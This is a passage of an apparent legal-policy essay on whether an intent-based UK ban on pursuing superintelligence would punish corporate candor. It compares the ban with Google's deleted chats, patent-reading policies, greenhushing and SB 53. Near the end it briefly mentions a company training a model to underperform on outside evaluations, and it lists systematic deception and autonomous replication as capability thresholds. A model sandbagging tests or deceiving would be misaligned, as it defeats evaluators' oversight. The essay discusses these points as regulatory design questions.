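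The third part requires her to ask questions. She would have a good defence if her manager lied to her convincingly, but she might not if he told her that the project was confidential and she went back to work. Seeing only part of a project would therefore protect her only if she had tried to find out about the rest. In the United States, prosecutors could convict the company by pooling her knowledge with her colleagues', but to convict her they would have to prove her own guilty mental state.

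Clause 22 might also widen the company's liability. Suppose a junior engineer secretly pursued superintelligence, and a court found the head of research "partly responsible". Clause 22 would treat the head of research as having committed the offence. A prosecutor could then argue that the company was guilty under section 250 because a senior manager had committed an offence. If that argument succeeded, Britain would have accidentally adopted something close to the American rule.

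The maximum sentence for the researcher would be life, although the judge would have to consider her role and how much control she had. Prosecutors would probably prefer her as a witness. The draft requires ministers to set up a whistleblowing scheme with immunity for people who report in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent breaches. But the immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, while the offences of pursuing superintelligence and automating research are in Parts 2 and 3. This is probably a drafting error, but until Parliament corrected it, a cautious lawyer might advise her to say nothing.

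## Whether a ban based on intent punishes candor

If a court can infer an unlawful aim from a mission statement, a warning to investors or a research memo, a developer that writes such things is easier to convict than one that does the same work quietly. Critics can object that the ban would punish candor as well as the pursuit of superintelligence. Lawyers might also advise the whole company to say nothing. The public would then lose warnings, because much of what outsiders know about automated AI research comes from voluntary disclosures, such as the access Anthropic gave METR.

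### The price of speaking openly

Suppose two companies do identical research and each has a turnover of £10 billion. Under ControlAI's draft of the UK bill, the maximum fine for each is 10% of turnover, or £1 billion. Suppose also that the company that talks about its goals has a 60% chance of conviction and the one that doesn't has a 20% chance (both figures are invented). At that maximum, the expected fine is £600 million for the open company and £200 million for the quiet one. Unless openness is worth more than £400 million in recruits, investment and public trust, the open company would do better to stop talking about its goals. Its directors might need openness to be worth much more, since they could also go to prison for life.

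A company with no unlawful aim has less to fear from speaking openly. If its chance of a wrongful conviction were 5% when open and 1% when quiet, openness would cost it only £40 million on average. If openness were worth £100 million to every company, only the innocent ones would keep talking. A slogan like "superintelligence for everyone" would then suggest innocence, and prosecutors would lose one of their easiest kinds of evidence.

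But a company that cannot mention superintelligence will find it harder to recruit researchers who want to build it and to raise billions from investors hoping to own it. Supporters of a ban could reasonably count that as a success.

### Google's deleted chats

Google's practice of teaching its staff to be careful in writing is well documented. According to *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*, a collection of extracts from the court record, the government's lawyers said Google had warned employees since at least 2003 that their words might come out in a lawsuit. In September 2008, Google changed the default setting for many chats to "history off", so that messages disappeared after 24 hours. One employee explained, "We have history off so that we can speak (more) freely." Another wrote, "Let's not talk about markets and market share via email."

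The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020. The Justice Department alleged that Google kept deleting these chats until 8 February 2023, more than two years into the case. Google denied mishandling evidence, according to The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024).

In a separate case, which the games company Epic brought over Google's app store, Judge James Donato told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. He called this remedy "reasonable and proportionate" (quoted in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*). The jury found for Epic in December 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Judge McKeown, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025). The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that supported Epic, had argued in its *Amicus Brief*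 that Google's deletions were partly to blame for any gaps in the proof of causation.

Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in the search case in August 2024. He imposed no sanction for the chats, because the sanctions the government wanted would not have changed his view of Google's liability. He wrote that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He thought this explained why the case lacked the openly hostile messages found in the *Microsoft* case.

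Mehta could decide the case without those messages because the government didn't have to prove what Google intended. A ban based on a developer's aim would require prosecutors to prove intent, so the same habits would protect an AI company better than they protected Google.

The Google record is good evidence of motive, since employees said why they were turning off their chat history. But it covers only one company, which was caught, so it can't show how common the practice is. It also can't show how Google's staff would have written if a lawsuit had been unlikely.

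### Engineers who don't read patents

In patent law, researchers have tried to measure whether a rule about knowledge encourages ignorance. A company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists. But under the statute that the Supreme Court applied in *Halo Electronics, Inc. v. Pulse Electronics, Inc.* (2016), courts can triple the damages. They generally do this only when the infringement was wilful, and wilfulness requires knowledge of the patent.

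Lemley (2008) wrote in *Ignoring Patents* that companies and lawyers therefore tell engineers not to read patents when they start their research. He mainly cited articles by other lawyers, which are decent evidence that lawyers give this advice but not that engineers follow it.

In a survey by the law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, 37% of researchers in electronics and software said somebody had told them not to read patents, according to Stanford Law School. Yet Ouellette reported in *Who reads patents?* (2017) that the fear of higher damages deterred few researchers across all fields. In her earlier survey of 211 nanotechnology researchers, 64% said they had read patents (IPWatchdog, 2013). So a company's policy can be much stricter than its engineers' habits, though some engineers may not admit in a survey whether they follow their lawyers' advice.

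*Halo* should have given companies more reason to avoid learning about patents. Previously, an infringer could often avoid higher damages with a reasonable defence that its lawyers had devised only for the trial. The Supreme Court shifted the focus to what the infringer knew when it infringed. Justice Breyer added that courts should not raise damages "simply because the infringer knew about the patent and nothing more" (quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Seagate washes up enhanced damages after Halo*).

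Sandrik (2021), in *An Empirical Study*, examined court decisions from 2010 to 2020. The share that found wilful infringement rose from 37.1% before *Halo* to 64.9% afterwards. Judges never increased the damages when they thought a wilful infringer had nonetheless acted in good faith, but they did in 87.5% of cases where the infringer had copied the patent directly. Sandrik concludes that reading patents does not by itself lead to higher damages, and that companies need not forbid it.

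Those figures weaken the lawyers' advice without refuting it. Wilfulness still requires knowledge of the patent, so a company whose engineers never read patents has removed one risk. Court decisions also leave out disputes that companies settled, and Sandrik suggests that defendants with the worst facts may have been the most likely to settle. But the advice also carries a risk. In a case about HTC's virtual reality headsets, a Texas judge, Rodney Gilstrap, questioned whether a policy of not reading patents can protect a company from a claim of wilfulness.

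If judges enforcing a superintelligence ban treated open discussion of risk as a sign of good faith, companies might be safer speaking openly than staying silent. But they would need years of decisions before they could rely on that, and the defendants in the first few cases would have spoken openly without knowing whether it would count against them.

### Companies that hide their climate goals

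Climate policy is a closer comparison because it involves public statements about aims. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies and reported that about a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicize them, a practice environmentalists call "greenhushing". By keeping its target private, a company avoids the accusations of hypocrisy, and perhaps the lawsuit, that could follow if it announced the target and missed it.

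A survey of this kind can show that companies with real goals plan to keep quiet about them, but not that fear of lawsuits is the reason. Executives may have other reasons, such as hostility from politicians or indifference from customers.

In *Greenhushing* (2017), Font, Elgammal and Lamond audited 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District and found that the owners mentioned only about 30% of their sustainable practices on their websites. This is better evidence of a gap between practice and publicity. But these owners were mostly worried about what their guests wanted to hear, so the study is little evidence of how a legal threat would affect an AI company.

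To isolate the effect of a law, researchers would need to follow similar companies before and after a change that applied to only some of them. None of the evidence from Google, patents or climate policy comes from such a comparison. Together it makes the candor objection plausible, but it doesn't show whether the loss of candor would be large or small.

### Requiring disclosure and protecting informants

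A legislature could respond by making disclosure mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, which would include using them as automated researchers.

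SB 53 would require the example developer to disclose its safety procedures but would let it keep quiet about its ultimate aim. The developer would have to publish a new model's intended uses, but it could truthfully answer "writing software." The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a company that stood to save £400 million by saying nothing. A legislature could raise the penalty and require developers to declare their aims, but the privilege against self-incrimination is an obstacle to requiring sworn declarations.

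Compulsory disclosure can also reduce voluntary disclosure. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule is sensible, but it gives a cautious lawyer a reason to cut a developer's disclosures to the required minimum.

Employees can tell regulators what their company won't. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a substantial danger to the public, but only if their work includes assessing or managing serious safety risks. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer on the automated-researcher team would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced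 a federal bill to give wider protection to people who report AI dangers, including contractors.

If a protected witness raised the quiet company's chance of conviction from 20% to 45%, the advantage of silence would shrink from £400 million to £150 million. But executives who fear informants tell their staff less, and a safety team that doesn't know about a project can't report it or warn the people running it about its dangers.

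### Credit for cooperation and penalties for deletion

Courts could instead reduce the fine for companies that were open about their intent. English judges normally reduce a sentence by up to a third for an early guilty plea. If they cut the open company's fine by a third for its candor, its expected fine would fall to £400 million, still twice the quiet company's. They would have to cut it by two-thirds to make the expected fines equal. A company that had openly pursued superintelligence would then be fined about £333 million if convicted, and a rich one might be willing to pay that.

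The US Justice Department goes further, generally declining to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. An attempt to build something that might escape human control could well count as aggravating. Such a policy should reward disclosures to the regulator rather than statements to the public, because otherwise companies would earn leniency by boasting.

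Penalties for destroying records reduce the advantage of staying silent. In the United States, a person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can already go to prison for up to 20 years. If officials caught and fined only half of the companies that deleted evidence, the fine would have to be £800 million to cancel the quiet company's £400 million advantage.

Such penalties would not affect a company that never wrote the evidence down. They might also discourage useful writing. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may prefer to say so in person if lawyers will keep every message for a decade. A complete archive of a laboratory's chats would also contain its best training methods, which would make it attractive to thieves.

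### Offences that ignore what developers say

A legislature could avoid most of the objection by defining offences by precursor capabilities, so that prosecutors rely on what a model can do. Hernández (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, supports this approach for a different reason. She objects to bans that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because by the time anyone proved that a system met the definition, there might be no court left to hear the case. She wants strict liability for crossing precise capability thresholds, and gives autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as examples.

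If legislators leave the definition vague or rely on limits on computing power, Hernández expects companies' in-house lawyers to find the grey areas and advise on how to get round the ban. She compares this to multinationals that avoid perhaps 80% of the effect of a tax law without breaking it. The lawyers' advice would obviously include what to put in writing. She also expected a ban to follow the EU's AI Act, with fines for deploying forbidden systems and no prohibition on developing them. ControlAI's later draft instead covers development and includes life sentences.

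Her nuclear comparison is weaker. She says treaties ban precursors such as 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, but a country can lawfully hold more than that under inspection, and the inspectors still have to work out what the uranium is for.

Strict liability for precursors would catch some harmless developers, and it would discourage candor about test results instead of goals. If a company commits an offence when its model passes a test, it has a reason not to run the test, much as a company worried about tripled damages has a reason to keep its engineers from reading patents. Parliament could require outside evaluators to do the testing, but they would need access to unreleased models and enough skill to notice if a company had trained a model to underperform.
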